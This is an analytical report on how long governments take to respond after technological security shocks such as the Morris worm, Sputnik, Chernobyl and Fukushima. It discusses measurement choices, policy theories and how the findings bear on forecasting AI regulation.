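# How long governments take to respond after technological security shocks

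## What counts as a shock, a response and a delay

A technological security shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that exposes a danger or a failure of protection. Examples include a computer worm that stops thousands of machines, a reactor accident, and a leak that reveals a secret surveillance programme. Governments often respond by issuing orders, passing statutes, writing rules, moving money or signing treaties. Some of these responses come within days and others take decades.

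People who forecast AI policy would like a single number for the delay between a shock and the government's response. A forecaster who expects a serious AI accident within a few years has to estimate when binding law would follow. If governments had reliably taken about a year to respond to comparable events, the forecaster could add a year to the expected date of the accident and estimate roughly how far the technology could advance before any new rule applied.

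*Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI governance from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, uses the Morris worm of 1988, the COVID-19 pandemic, the birth of gene-edited babies in China and the nuclear arms race to show how governments recognise danger late or act on it late. It dates government concern with cybersecurity from the day after the worm, and it counts two decades of escalation before the first effective nuclear treaties. Both statements are defensible, but they involve different kinds of response. After the worm, one agency opened a small office, whereas the treaties needed the consent of rival powers, so an average of the two delays would describe neither.

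### Start, response and end point

A delay is the time between a starting date and the date of a response. Both dates depend on decisions an analyst makes before looking at any history.

A delay can be measured from the day the event happens, the day someone discovers it, or the day the public learns of it. These usually fall on the same day for a plane crash, but they can be many months apart for a computer break-in, because intruders hide and victims are slow to admit a loss. The disclosure date, when the shock becomes public, is the best default for a study of politics, since voters and most legislators cannot react to an event they have not heard of. However, officials who learn of a breach in secret can act before disclosure, and a study of how long people went unprotected should count from the event itself.

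A response is a dated government act that the shock prompted. Its speed depends heavily on who has to agree to it. An agency that already has the legal power it needs (existing authority) can act on one official's decision. A US statute needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. Budget changes tend to wait for the yearly spending round, rules often can't be issued until a statute permits them, and a treaty needs the agreement of other governments.

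A law can be dated by its proposal, enactment, entry into force or first enforcement, so the measured delay depends on which date is used. The enactment lag runs from the disclosure of a shock to a signed statute or an adopted treaty. The implementation lag runs from then until the obligations apply and officials can enforce them. If a legislature passes a law eight months after disclosure and gives companies thirty months to comply, the enactment lag is eight months, but the danger goes without a legal check for more than three years.

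A delay can be measured from three possible starts to four possible end points for each of five kinds of response, so one shock can have up to sixty delays. Some combinations don't occur, but two careful researchers can still study the same event and publish delays that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The Morris worm

The worm of November 1988 shows how widely measured delays can differ. On 2 November Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted the program to spread quietly, so it asked each computer whether it already had a copy and moved on if the answer was yes. He feared that programmers would defeat it by making their computers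 falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine, and computers crashed as duplicates piled up.

According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, the worm reportedly reached up to 6,000 computers. That figure apparently came from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at one university. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. Most sites had removed the worm after two days, and it did no permanent damage. Many sites reported it within an hour of its appearance, so the event, its discovery and its disclosure happened at almost the same time, and it hardly matters which one is used as the starting date.

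The measured delay depends heavily on which response is counted. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, had created the network from which the Internet grew. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA's deputy director ran into the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, and they agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. This became the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Even for this one response, the delay depends on which date is used. The article puts DARPA's announcement on 6 December, while a surviving copy of the press release from DARPA (1988) is dated 13 December. CERT could open so fast partly because it required little of anyone. It had a core of five people, DARPA's money, and no authority to order a network to do anything.

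Prosecutors also used an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As amended in 1986, it made it a crime to enter certain computers without authorization and cause loss. It was uncertain whether the act covered worms. GAO warned in June 1989 that no federal law dealt specifically with viruses, that the 1986 act was untested against them, and that it left words such as "access" undefined. Six weeks later a grand jury indicted Morris under it. Associated Press' *Cornell Student Indicted Over Mass Computer Virus* (1989) reported that he was the first person charged under the 1986 act. A jury found him guilty, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

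Several attempts to pass new legislation failed. Two House bills on viruses were pending by June 1989, and both died. In April 1990 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced S. 2476, which would have made it a felony to harm a computer intentionally by transmitting code to it and a misdemeanour to do so recklessly, according to his office's summary in Computer Underground Digest's *Proposed changes in Computer Abuse Act (S.2476)* (1990). The Congressional Record's *Computer Abuse Act* index entry shows the Senate taking up the bill on 25 October 1990, but the House did not consider it in that Congress. A successor bill also failed. *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?* (1994), a law review survey that cites sources as late as March 1994, reports that the 1986 act was still in force with only minor changes.

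In September 1994, President Clinton signed a large crime bill that rewrote the paragraph under which the jury had convicted Morris. The text in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* punishes anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" with intent to do damage. The quoted words come from Leahy's 1990 bill. The copy is labeled an act of 1992, a label presumably left over from the failed attempt in the previous Congress.

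| Government act | Date | Delay from 2 November 1988 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to start CERT | 14 November 1988 | 12 days | Existing authority |
| Announcement of CERT | 6 or 13 December 1988 | 34 or 41 days | Existing authority |
| Senate subcommittee hearing on viruses | 15 May 1989 | 194 days | Existing authority |
| Indictment of Morris | 26 July 1989 | 266 days | Statute of 1986 |
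| Introduction of S. 2476 | 19 April 1990 | 533 days | Proposal only |
| Judgment against Morris | 16 May 1990 | 560 days | Statute of 1986 |
| Rewritten computer-crime provision | September 1994 | About 5 years 10 months | New statute |

The wording and target of the 1994 provision are reasons to include it in the table as a response to the worm. But it came almost six years later, as part of a general crime bill, and the Michelangelo virus had caused its own international scare in 1992. The usual verdict is that the worm led to an emergency team and a prosecution but to no comparable new law. That is fair if a law counts only when it passes while the shock is still the main reason for it. Without that condition, the enactment lag is nearly six years.

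It can also be hard to tell whether a shock prompted a response. GAO's report on the Morris worm came out 222 days after the worm's release, but its covering letter cites a congressional request of 14 October 1988, nineteen days before the release, along with later agreements about the report's scope. If that date is right, part of the response began before the shock. Counting only new laws as responses creates another problem. Morris was convicted under a statute passed two years before the worm, so a legislature that prepared well would look as if it had done nothing.

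### Why the theories give no fixed delay

This report's definition of a shock starts from political scientist Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024), which Birkland co-wrote, defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. The worm meets all of these criteria. Such an event is called "potential" because no one can tell beforehand whether it will have a substantial effect on the political agenda.

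Birkland's account implies that attention should jump soon after disclosure, and that advocates then use the event to argue that existing policy has failed. But attention does not necessarily produce laws. *Learning from Crisis*, by Anderson, Albright and colleagues, examines how US state legislatures responded to COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. It finds that members introduced far more bills than they passed, and that most of the laws they passed were narrow measures for channelling temporary federal aid. The paper also describes how the pandemic failed most of Birkland's tests, being neither sudden nor local, yet pushed nearly everything else off the agenda. So Birkland's definition cannot reliably identify the events that matter, let alone predict how many months a response will take.

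In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon argued that policy change takes more than attention. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood and the balance of power. Change becomes likely when all three meet, which they can do only during a limited period called a policy window. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs join the streams, and they need to have their solution ready before they draw attention to the problem.

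Kingdon's scheme predicts which shocks should produce law sooner, but not how long the law will take. Law should come sooner when somebody has already written a bill, draft rule or treaty text than when officials must start from nothing. The worm doesn't fit this prediction well. The problem was plain and two bills were pending within eight months, so by elimination the political stream must have been missing. Perhaps the prosecution made a new statute seem less urgent, but the evidence does not settle it. Reasoning by elimination is the weak point of the scheme, because after the fact an observer can always find some stream that was missing.

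*Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) restates Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which leaders receive far more information than they can handle. They take up a few urgent matters and leave the rest to officials who follow standard procedures and may lack the authority for big decisions. Policy in most fields therefore barely changes for long periods and then shifts abruptly. The theory describes 1988 to 1994 well. DARPA and the prosecutors did at once, or fairly soon, what their existing powers allowed, while Congress let the matter wait until a crime bill came along.

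The theory implies little or no change after most shocks and large, rapid change after a few. An average across all shocks can therefore be far from nearly every actual case. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, introducing fourteen studies of policymaking under pressure, conclude that crises can also reinforce inertia or bring symbolic responses instead of real ones. Researchers have tested these theories on large sets of events, but none of the theories includes a fixed length for the delay, only conditions that should shorten or lengthen it.

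### Two traps in collecting cases

Measuring the delay requires a list of shocks. The easiest way to make one is to start from famous laws and look for the events that led to them, but then the list includes only shocks that were followed by a law. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* has a similar problem, since each of its main historical cases ends in some official action, however late. This does no harm in a commentary about warning signs, but it would distort an estimate of how often and how fast governments act.

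Counting only the shocks that led to statutes can make governments seem quicker to respond than they are. In a made-up example, four of ten shocks led to statutes, after 2, 5, 9 and 20 months. Another four had led to nothing after three years or longer, and the last two happened only four months before data collection ended, with no statute so far. An analyst who starts from the statutes would report a mean delay of nine months, with three of the four statutes passed within a year. But of the eight shocks old enough to judge, only three led to a statute within a year. The nine-month mean is arithmetically correct, but it is a poor forecast for the next shock because it assumes that a statute will follow.

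A study should choose its shocks by features that were visible at the time, such as the number of people affected or the amount of press coverage, and only then look up what governments did. This method would include the Morris worm, which a list of cybersecurity statutes and their causes would probably leave out.

The two recent shocks in the example are censored cases, meaning that no response had come by the time the data were complete. Dropping them discards the fact that four months passed without a law. Coding them as "never" is worse, since a law may be weeks off. The worm was still a censored case in the spring of 1994, more than five years on. A careful legal survey available then reported that the amendments had failed, but the law arrived that September. Statisticians handle such cases by estimating the hazard rate, the chance that a response comes in the next period given that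 it has not come yet.

Censoring matters most for recent events. If an AI incident is six months old, any statute passed in response so far took six months or less, and any slower responses have not happened yet. An analyst who averages only the responses on record will therefore find that governments act quickly after AI incidents, even if they are no faster than before.

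## Sputnik and the Soviet atomic bomb

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did no harm, unlike the Morris worm, which crashed some computers. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957, and the rocket that carried it frightened Americans because it could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 also hurt no Americans, but it showed that the Soviet Union could build a bomb years sooner than US officials expected. Some AI releases since 2022 have been shocks of this kind too. Such shocks leave no victims to compensate and no faulty machine to ban, so governments mostly respond by spending money to catch up.

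Sputnik surprised the public far more than it surprised the government. In 1955 Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told President Eisenhower that the first country to orbit a satellite would win considerable prestige. In November 1956 Eisenhower received an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union could launch one after November 1957. On 27 August 1957, 38 days before Sputnik, Moscow announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. The test was more serious militarily than Sputnik, but many Americans took the announcement for propaganda, and it brought no comparable response. A list of shocks compiled by working backwards from the laws of 1958 would probably omit the missile test.

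### Two laws and an agency in eleven months

| Government act | Date | Days from Sputnik | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower names a science adviser | 7 November 1957 | 34 | A science committee in a defence planning office |
| Senate hearings open | 25 November 1957 | 52 | An idle subcommittee from the Korean War |
| Directive creating ARPA | 7 February 1958 | 126 | The armed services' missile and satellite projects |
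| Space Act signed | 29 July 1958 | 298 | A civilian aviation research agency |
| National Defense Education Act becomes law | 2 September 1958 | 333 | Several failed education bills |
| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 362 | The same aviation agency's staff and laboratories |

Even politicians who stood to gain from Sputnik were slow to act on it. NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) collects the memories of seven people involved in the law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). George Reedy, an adviser to the Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, recalled letting the subject "vegetate" for about two weeks. Then a fellow Democrat persuaded him that space could hurt the Republicans and even make Johnson president. Reedy wrote Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October, and Johnson's hearings opened 39 days later.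 Reedy thought the Space Act was one of only three or four major American laws of the century to begin in Congress instead of the White House. However, he was on Johnson's side, and Eisenhower had spoken publicly of a civilian space agency on 13 November, before the hearings began. Other participants also remembered the president as reluctant, though.

Creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) required less agreement than passing a statute but still took four months. Neil McElroy, who became defence secretary five days after Sputnik, told Congress on 20 November that he wanted one agency to run research on satellites and missile defence. His lawyers said he could set it up under existing authority. The armed services fought the plan because each hoped to control future weapons and their funding. The Air Force argued that the secretary had no legal power to let contracts or run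 laboratories, and the joint chiefs formally refused to agree. Eisenhower, who detested the rivalry between the services, backed McElroy in his State of the Union message in January. A powerful House chairman then disputed whether the secretary could create such an agency without a new law. McElroy issued the directive on 7 February, according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. CERT, which the same agency later started quickly under the name DARPA, did not threaten anyone's budget.

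The Eisenhower administration took five months after Sputnik to decide which agency should handle space, then four weeks to send Congress the bill that became the Space Act. In the winter of 1957–58 members of Congress proposed a cabinet department for science, or control of space by the Atomic Energy Commission. NASA's history of its origins describes a February 1958 memorandum by S. Paul Johnston, a member of a White House panel studying the options. Johnston thought that a new agency would take too long to set up and that ARPA would put military interests above scientific ones. He saw the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had done aviation research for some forty years, as the logical choice. Eisenhower accepted that plan on 5 March, 152 days after Sputnik. His budget office then drafted a bill in three weeks and sent it to Congress on 2 April.

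Of the 298 days between Sputnik and the president's signature, officials spent 152 settling on a proposal and 28 writing it up and sending it to Congress. Passage took the other 118. It might have been faster without a dispute over a policy board that Eisenhower thought would usurp his powers. He and Johnson settled the dispute on 7 July by making the president the board's chairman. The implementation lag was only 64 days because NASA took over a working agency, NACA, which supplied about 8,000 of its first 8,240 staff.

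The National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages, grew out of efforts that predated Sputnik. The Senate had repeatedly passed bills to help pay for schools and teachers' salaries, but they had all died in the House. Some failed because business groups opposed federal involvement in local schools, and the rest because of disputes about race and religion. Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama had also kept introducing education bills, as WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* recounts. In an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, said he wrote to its chairman soon after Sputnik that the satellite was their opportunity. He and his colleagues spent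 several weeks asking scientific societies and teachers what they needed, and they had a bill by January. McClure chose the title, which he called "God-awful", because he thought nobody could attack a defence bill.

The text of the 1958 bill was largely new, although the case looks like a ready proposal meeting its policy window. According to a summary on the Senate Historical Office's page *Stewart E. McClure*, he suggested repackaging a bill already under consideration as defence. In the interview, however, the old bills are mostly about buildings and pay, and the 1958 bill grew out of the consultations that followed Sputnik. Before then, there was already a group of legislators and staff who wanted federal money for education and knew why they had lost. McClure was also recalling his proudest achievement after twenty-five years, and others were working in the field. *Knowledgeable Human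 Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012) describes official committees that had been studying the shortage of scientists and engineers since 1953, and Sputnik drew attention to their work.

### The money came later

Eisenhower signed these laws but did not want a spending race. He believed the Soviet Union hoped to weaken the United States by provoking it into ruinous military budgets at every crisis, and he expected American nuclear superiority to last some years. He judged space projects by their value to national security. On 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders that he would rather have a good Redstone, an army missile, than hit the Moon, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". When a senator brought up the prestige of getting there first, he agreed that work could proceed if an existing rocket would do the job, but he still refused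 an all-out effort.

The figures below are in millions of dollars. The NASA figures come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* and show budget authority, the money an agency may commit. The figures for the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research and science education, come from the foundation (NSF). The US fiscal year then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1959 was the first full budget year after Sputnik.

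| Fiscal year | NASA | National Science Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | – | 38.6 |
| 1958 | – | 49.5 |
| 1959 | 331 | 132.9 |
| 1960 | 524 | 158.6 |
| 1961 | 964 | 175.0 |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 260.8 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 320.8 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 354.6 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 416.0 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 466.0 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 465.1 |

The National Science Foundation already had its programmes and legal powers, and Congress gave it 2.7 times as much in the first full budget year after Sputnik. Its budget grew more slowly after that. Part of NASA's first budget came from other departments, because Eisenhower transferred their projects and funds to it. ARPA had about half a billion dollars for fiscal 1959, but much of it was for work that the armed services had already begun, and the transfer of space projects cut its budget to about $200 million by 1961. New agencies can therefore start with large budgets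 without the government spending much more.

NASA's budget authority peaked in fiscal 1965, which began six years and nine months after Sputnik and almost six years after the Space Act. OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* shows outlays peaking a year later, in fiscal 1966, at $5.9 billion. A forecaster who counted the Space Act as the American response to Sputnik would record a delay of ten months, but NASA's budget for fiscal 1961, the last that Congress passed before the next big shock, was under a fifth of its later peak.

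That shock came on 12 April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. On 25 May, 43 days later, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. NASA's budget had already grown by 58 per cent in 1960 and 84 per cent in 1961. Growth at that average rate would have brought it to about $4.8 billion by 1964, close to the actual figure, so the later increases in the table may not be due to Gagarin's flight.

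The requests for fiscal 1962 are better evidence, because they show what each administration planned. Eisenhower's last budget, prepared before he left office in January 1961, asked for $1.11 billion for NASA, only 15 per cent more than the year before. In March, before Gagarin flew, Kennedy's budget office approved $1.24 billion. A House bill dated 24 May, the day before Kennedy's Moon speech, set the figure at $1.36 billion. Congress finally appropriated $1.67 billion, and later additions brought the year's total to $1.83 billion, nearly two-thirds above Eisenhower's request. The following year's budget doubled that. NASA's growth would have slowed sharply under Eisenhower's request, but it sped up instead. Gagarin's flight was probably a large part of the reason, though Kennedy had already begun to raise the figure, and the failure of a US-backed invasion of Cuba a few days after the flight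 gave him another reason to want a success.

### The atomic test and the Korean War

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Truman told the public on 23 September. On 31 January 1950, 130 days after that disclosure, Truman announced that work on a hydrogen bomb would continue and ordered a review of national security policy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the review. The resulting paper, NSC-68, went to the National Security Council on 14 April 1950, 203 days after disclosure. NSC-68 was also a response to the Communist victory in China's civil war in October 1949 and to Republican accusations that the administration was losing China.

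NSC-68 rejected isolation, war and a continuation of existing policy, and called for a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. It warned of a disastrous situation by 1954 if nothing changed. It recommended higher taxes and cuts in spending outside defence and foreign aid (extracts in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War*), but did not estimate the cost of the build-up. Truman wanted to restrain defence spending and expected to face voters in two years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, he neither accepted nor rejected the paper and asked for a study of what it would cost. He still had not approved it when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June.

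Defence funding then rose very quickly. Truman had proposed $13 billion for fiscal 1951, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts the eventual figure at $58 billion, which probably counts funds that Congress approved rather than cash spent in the year. The war grew when China entered it late in 1950. The Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* describes how, by April 1951, officials had budgets ready to carry out the full NSC-68 programme and finish it before the original date of mid-1954. That was a year after Nitze's group had finished its paper and about nineteen months after Truman disclosed the atomic test.

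Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state and a supporter of NSC-68, later said that "Korea saved us". His remark suggests a general pattern in which one shock sets the direction of policy and a later one releases the money. Historians have disputed Acheson's claim, but the pattern fits 1949 to 1951 fairly well. The war would have required money with or without a strategy paper, but the 1951 plans also included a huge expansion of forces and military aid for the defence of Europe, while the administration was seeking no more than an acceptable ceasefire in Korea. NSC-68 explains those plans better than the cost of the fighting alone. The paper was also secret, so the direction it set was known only inside the government, and Truman could have quietly dropped it if the invasion had not happened.

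The pattern fits the space race less well. Sputnik brought some new money at once, including for the science foundation, and Gagarin's flight changed what the money was spent on as well as the amount. The Space Act had not committed the United States to a Moon landing, and Eisenhower had resisted spending heavily on feats of that kind. After 1961, such feats made up most of NASA's work. Statista reports that human spaceflight took well over half of the agency's budget in most of these years and about two-thirds in 1965.

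The pattern of a second shock releasing money is also hard to use for forecasting. Sputnik II, which carried a dog into orbit in November 1957, and Sputnik III, which weighed well over a ton and launched in May 1958, did not overcome Eisenhower's objections to heavy spending. Both are now often overlooked because the money did not follow. The shocks that people remember as decisive came nine months after the disclosure of the atomic test and three and a half years after Sputnik. In each case, the wait for money depended mainly on when another government chose to act.

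## Nuclear accidents and the treaties that followed

International responses to three nuclear accidents varied widely. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led to no treaty. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 led to two within five months, but a treaty on reactor safety took eight years. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, governments agreed only on a voluntary plan.

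Delays for Chernobyl are counted from 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, when workers at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout and Moscow admitted the accident. Governments cooperate on civilian nuclear power through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

| Accident | Response | Date | Delay | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Orders to modify similar US reactors | May 1979 | About 2 months | Existing authority |
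| | Industry inspection body | December 1979 | About 8 months | Private agreement |
| | US rule on emergency plans | August 1980 | About 17 months | Agency rule |
| | IAEA guidelines on reporting accidents | January 1985 | About 5 years 9 months | Voluntary |
| Chernobyl | Conventions on notification and assistance | 26 September 1986 | 151 days | Treaties |
| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 17 June 1994 | 8 years 2 months | Treaty |
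| Fukushima | German phase-out law signed | 31 July 2011 | 142 days | Statute |
| | IAEA action plan | 22 September 2011 | 195 days | Voluntary |
| | New Japanese regulator opens | 19 September 2012 | 558 days | Statute |

### Responses at home

The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area for fear of worse. The United States could respond without the agreement of other governments. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to order changes at reactors and used it within weeks. In October 1979 a presidential commission reported serious faults in operator training and emergency planning. In December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and lets them compare their results.

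Germany passed its law quickly, although the Fukushima accident was some 9,000 kilometres away. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had the oldest reactors shut down under existing authority, which a court later found it had misused in at least one state. The law that followed closed eight reactors at once and the other nine in stages. Most of its content dated from a phase-out that an earlier government had legislated in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had postponed those closures only a few months before the accident. The enactment lag was under five months, but full implementation took almost twelve more years, until the last reactors closed in April 2023.

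After the Fukushima accident, Japan had to create a new nuclear regulator. Its existing safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government proposed replacing it with a separate body that would open in April 2012. The opposition, which could block bills in the upper house, wanted a more independent regulator. Parliament passed a compromise in June, and the new authority opened in September.

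### What the IAEA had ready in 1986

Before Chernobyl, governments had accepted almost no binding international rules on the safety of nuclear plants. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) contrasts this with ships and aircraft, which had long been subject to such rules. Because a power station stays in one country, governments regarded its safety as that country's business.

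Governments had already considered agreements on accidents. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's review in the IAEA's own magazine, traces the agency's plan for sending help after an accident back to 1959. In 1967 the IAEA's board, made up of member governments, gave up on a general treaty about emergency assistance and circulated model agreements that neighbouring states could adapt. After Three Mile Island, the United States, the Netherlands and Sweden asked for a convention. The members thought negotiating one would take too long, so they decided to start with advice that might later serve as the basis for a treaty. Experts produced guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on reporting accidents a year later.

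Much of the notification treaty came from these guidelines. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), an accident was reportable if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The 1986 convention uses the same phrase to define the duty to notify. Both texts also list nearly the same information to be reported: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, measurements of radioactivity and the steps taken to protect the public. The convention's drafters mainly had to turn advice to neighbours into an obligation towards any state that might be affected. The Soviet Union had sent experts or observers to the 1984 meeting where the guidelines were written.

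### From Chernobyl to two conventions

On 5 May 1986, a week after disclosure, the leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for a convention that would build on the IAEA guidelines, according to their statement in the Reagan Library (1986). Australia proposed agreements on both notification and assistance in early May, and West Germany pressed for special meetings of the IAEA's governing bodies. On 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for safe nuclear power. The IAEA's board ordered both agreements to be drafted on 21 May, 23 days after disclosure.

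The agency's staff then prepared working drafts. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July, divided the work among three groups and finished on 15 August. Governments had six weeks to review the result before a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted it on 26 September. The formal negotiation took 26 of the 151 days.

The drafters finished ten days before Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts at a review meeting in Vienna. They could finish before then because a duty to warn other countries does not depend on why a reactor exploded. A treaty on reactor design would have had to wait at least until that explanation.

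The main dispute was about nuclear weapons. Most states wanted a duty to report every accident, including those with warheads and weapons tests. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The compromise was an article under which states "may" report accidents that the treaty does not otherwise cover. Italy still reserved its position. Luxembourg's expert thought his government was unlikely to sign the convention on assistance, because the text left open who would pay.

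The duties were also narrow in other ways. The state where an accident happens decides whether the release could matter to anyone else, and the text sets no threshold. Canada, Portugal and Switzerland asked for a clearer standard but did not get one. A state asked for help must reply promptly but may refuse. France declared that it could withhold information if its national security was at risk. Neither convention requires a government to make a reactor safer, and the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the special session, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. Several delegations welcomed that the treaties would cost almost nothing.

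The conventions' requirements for taking effect were also unusually easy to meet. Each needed the consent of only three states, which a state could give by signing. The notification convention was in force by 27 October 1986, 31 days after its adoption, and the assistance convention by the following February.

### The treaty that took eight years

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does cover how states regulate and run reactors, came much later. The IAEA updated its voluntary safety codes in 1988, but the call for work towards a binding agreement came from a conference in September 1991, five years and four months after Chernobyl. Negotiations then lasted until June 1994, so about two-thirds of the delay passed before anyone was drafting a treaty.

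When talks began, states with few or no reactors wanted a treaty that covered the whole nuclear industry, including its waste, and some wanted compulsory IAEA inspections. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted general principles for power stations only, and they largely got their way. Member states must maintain an independent regulator and report every three years to a meeting where the others question them. The drafters relied on this peer pressure instead of penalties. The convention needed 22 ratifications, 17 of them from countries with reactors, and did not enter into force until October 1996.

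How far this treaty was a response to Chernobyl is debatable. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, secretary to the expert group that drafted it, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume that its political origin was a wish to prevent accidents, and that its European sponsors wanted something to present at the 1992 environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro. However, its clause on upgrading or closing unsafe plants was plainly aimed at Soviet-designed reactors. The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe had probably made those reactors easier to discuss openly and more urgent for Western governments.

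Rules for compensating victims across borders took longer still. In 1988, states linked two older treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, building on work from the 1970s. They agreed to revise one treaty in 1997 and the other in 2004, but the 2004 changes did not take effect until 2022.

Jankowitsch-Prevor also lists treaties that followed other disasters, and the delays vary as much. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil off Cornwall in March 1967, and states adopted a convention on liability for oil pollution 32 months later. A bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988, and a convention on marking plastic explosives so that detectors can find them followed 26 months later. The chemical accident at Seveso, Italy, in July 1976 contributed to a treaty on hazardous waste in March 1989, almost thirteen years later. But that treaty owed more to a 1983 scandal over missing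 drums of Seveso's waste, and counting from the scandal halves the delay. Her list starts from treaties, so it leaves out accidents that led to none.

### The ozone hole and the choice of a starting date

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, on 16 September 1987. The enactment lag is 28 months from the report of the hole and more than thirteen years from the chemists' warning.

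By the definition of a shock used for the other cases, the count should start with the report of the ozone hole in May 1985, because the warning of 1974 was a hypothesis and not a sudden event. Counting from 1985, however, gives the hole much of the credit for work already under way. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985, two months before the report, governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer and agreed to aim for a protocol on CFCs by 1987 if possible. The protocol therefore arrived on the schedule they had set before the shock. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks, though it surely kept the subject in the news.

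The five-month figure for Chernobyl depends just as much on the starting date. The same two treaties took seven and a half years if the count starts with Three Mile Island, which revived the idea of a convention, and more than nineteen years if it starts with the IAEA's abandoned attempt of 1967.

### Five conditions for an agreement

Analysts who study how an AI disaster might lead to international rules have compared several of these cases and proposed five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an institution with expertise and the standing to convene governments already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a workable solution is available. The table applies these conditions to the four shocks.

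| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not before the treaty |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Slight | Expected |
| Aligned interests | No | On warnings, not on reactor safety | No | By 1987 |
| Ready solution | In part | For warnings and assistance | In part | Largely |
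| New treaty | None | 5 months and 8 years | None | 28 months |

Chernobyl is the main evidence that an existing institution helps governments reach agreement. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, but it might have been reluctant to attend a conference called by Western governments. Even the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, whose supporters set out to avoid slow procedures, took fourteen months. But the IAEA also existed during the accidents of 1979 and 2011, so an institution may speed up an agreement without being enough to produce one.

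Of the proposed explanations for a quick response, a clear cause has the weakest support. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol based on an older theory of ozone depletion and forecasts of future damage. Two weeks later, results from an aircraft expedition confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole.

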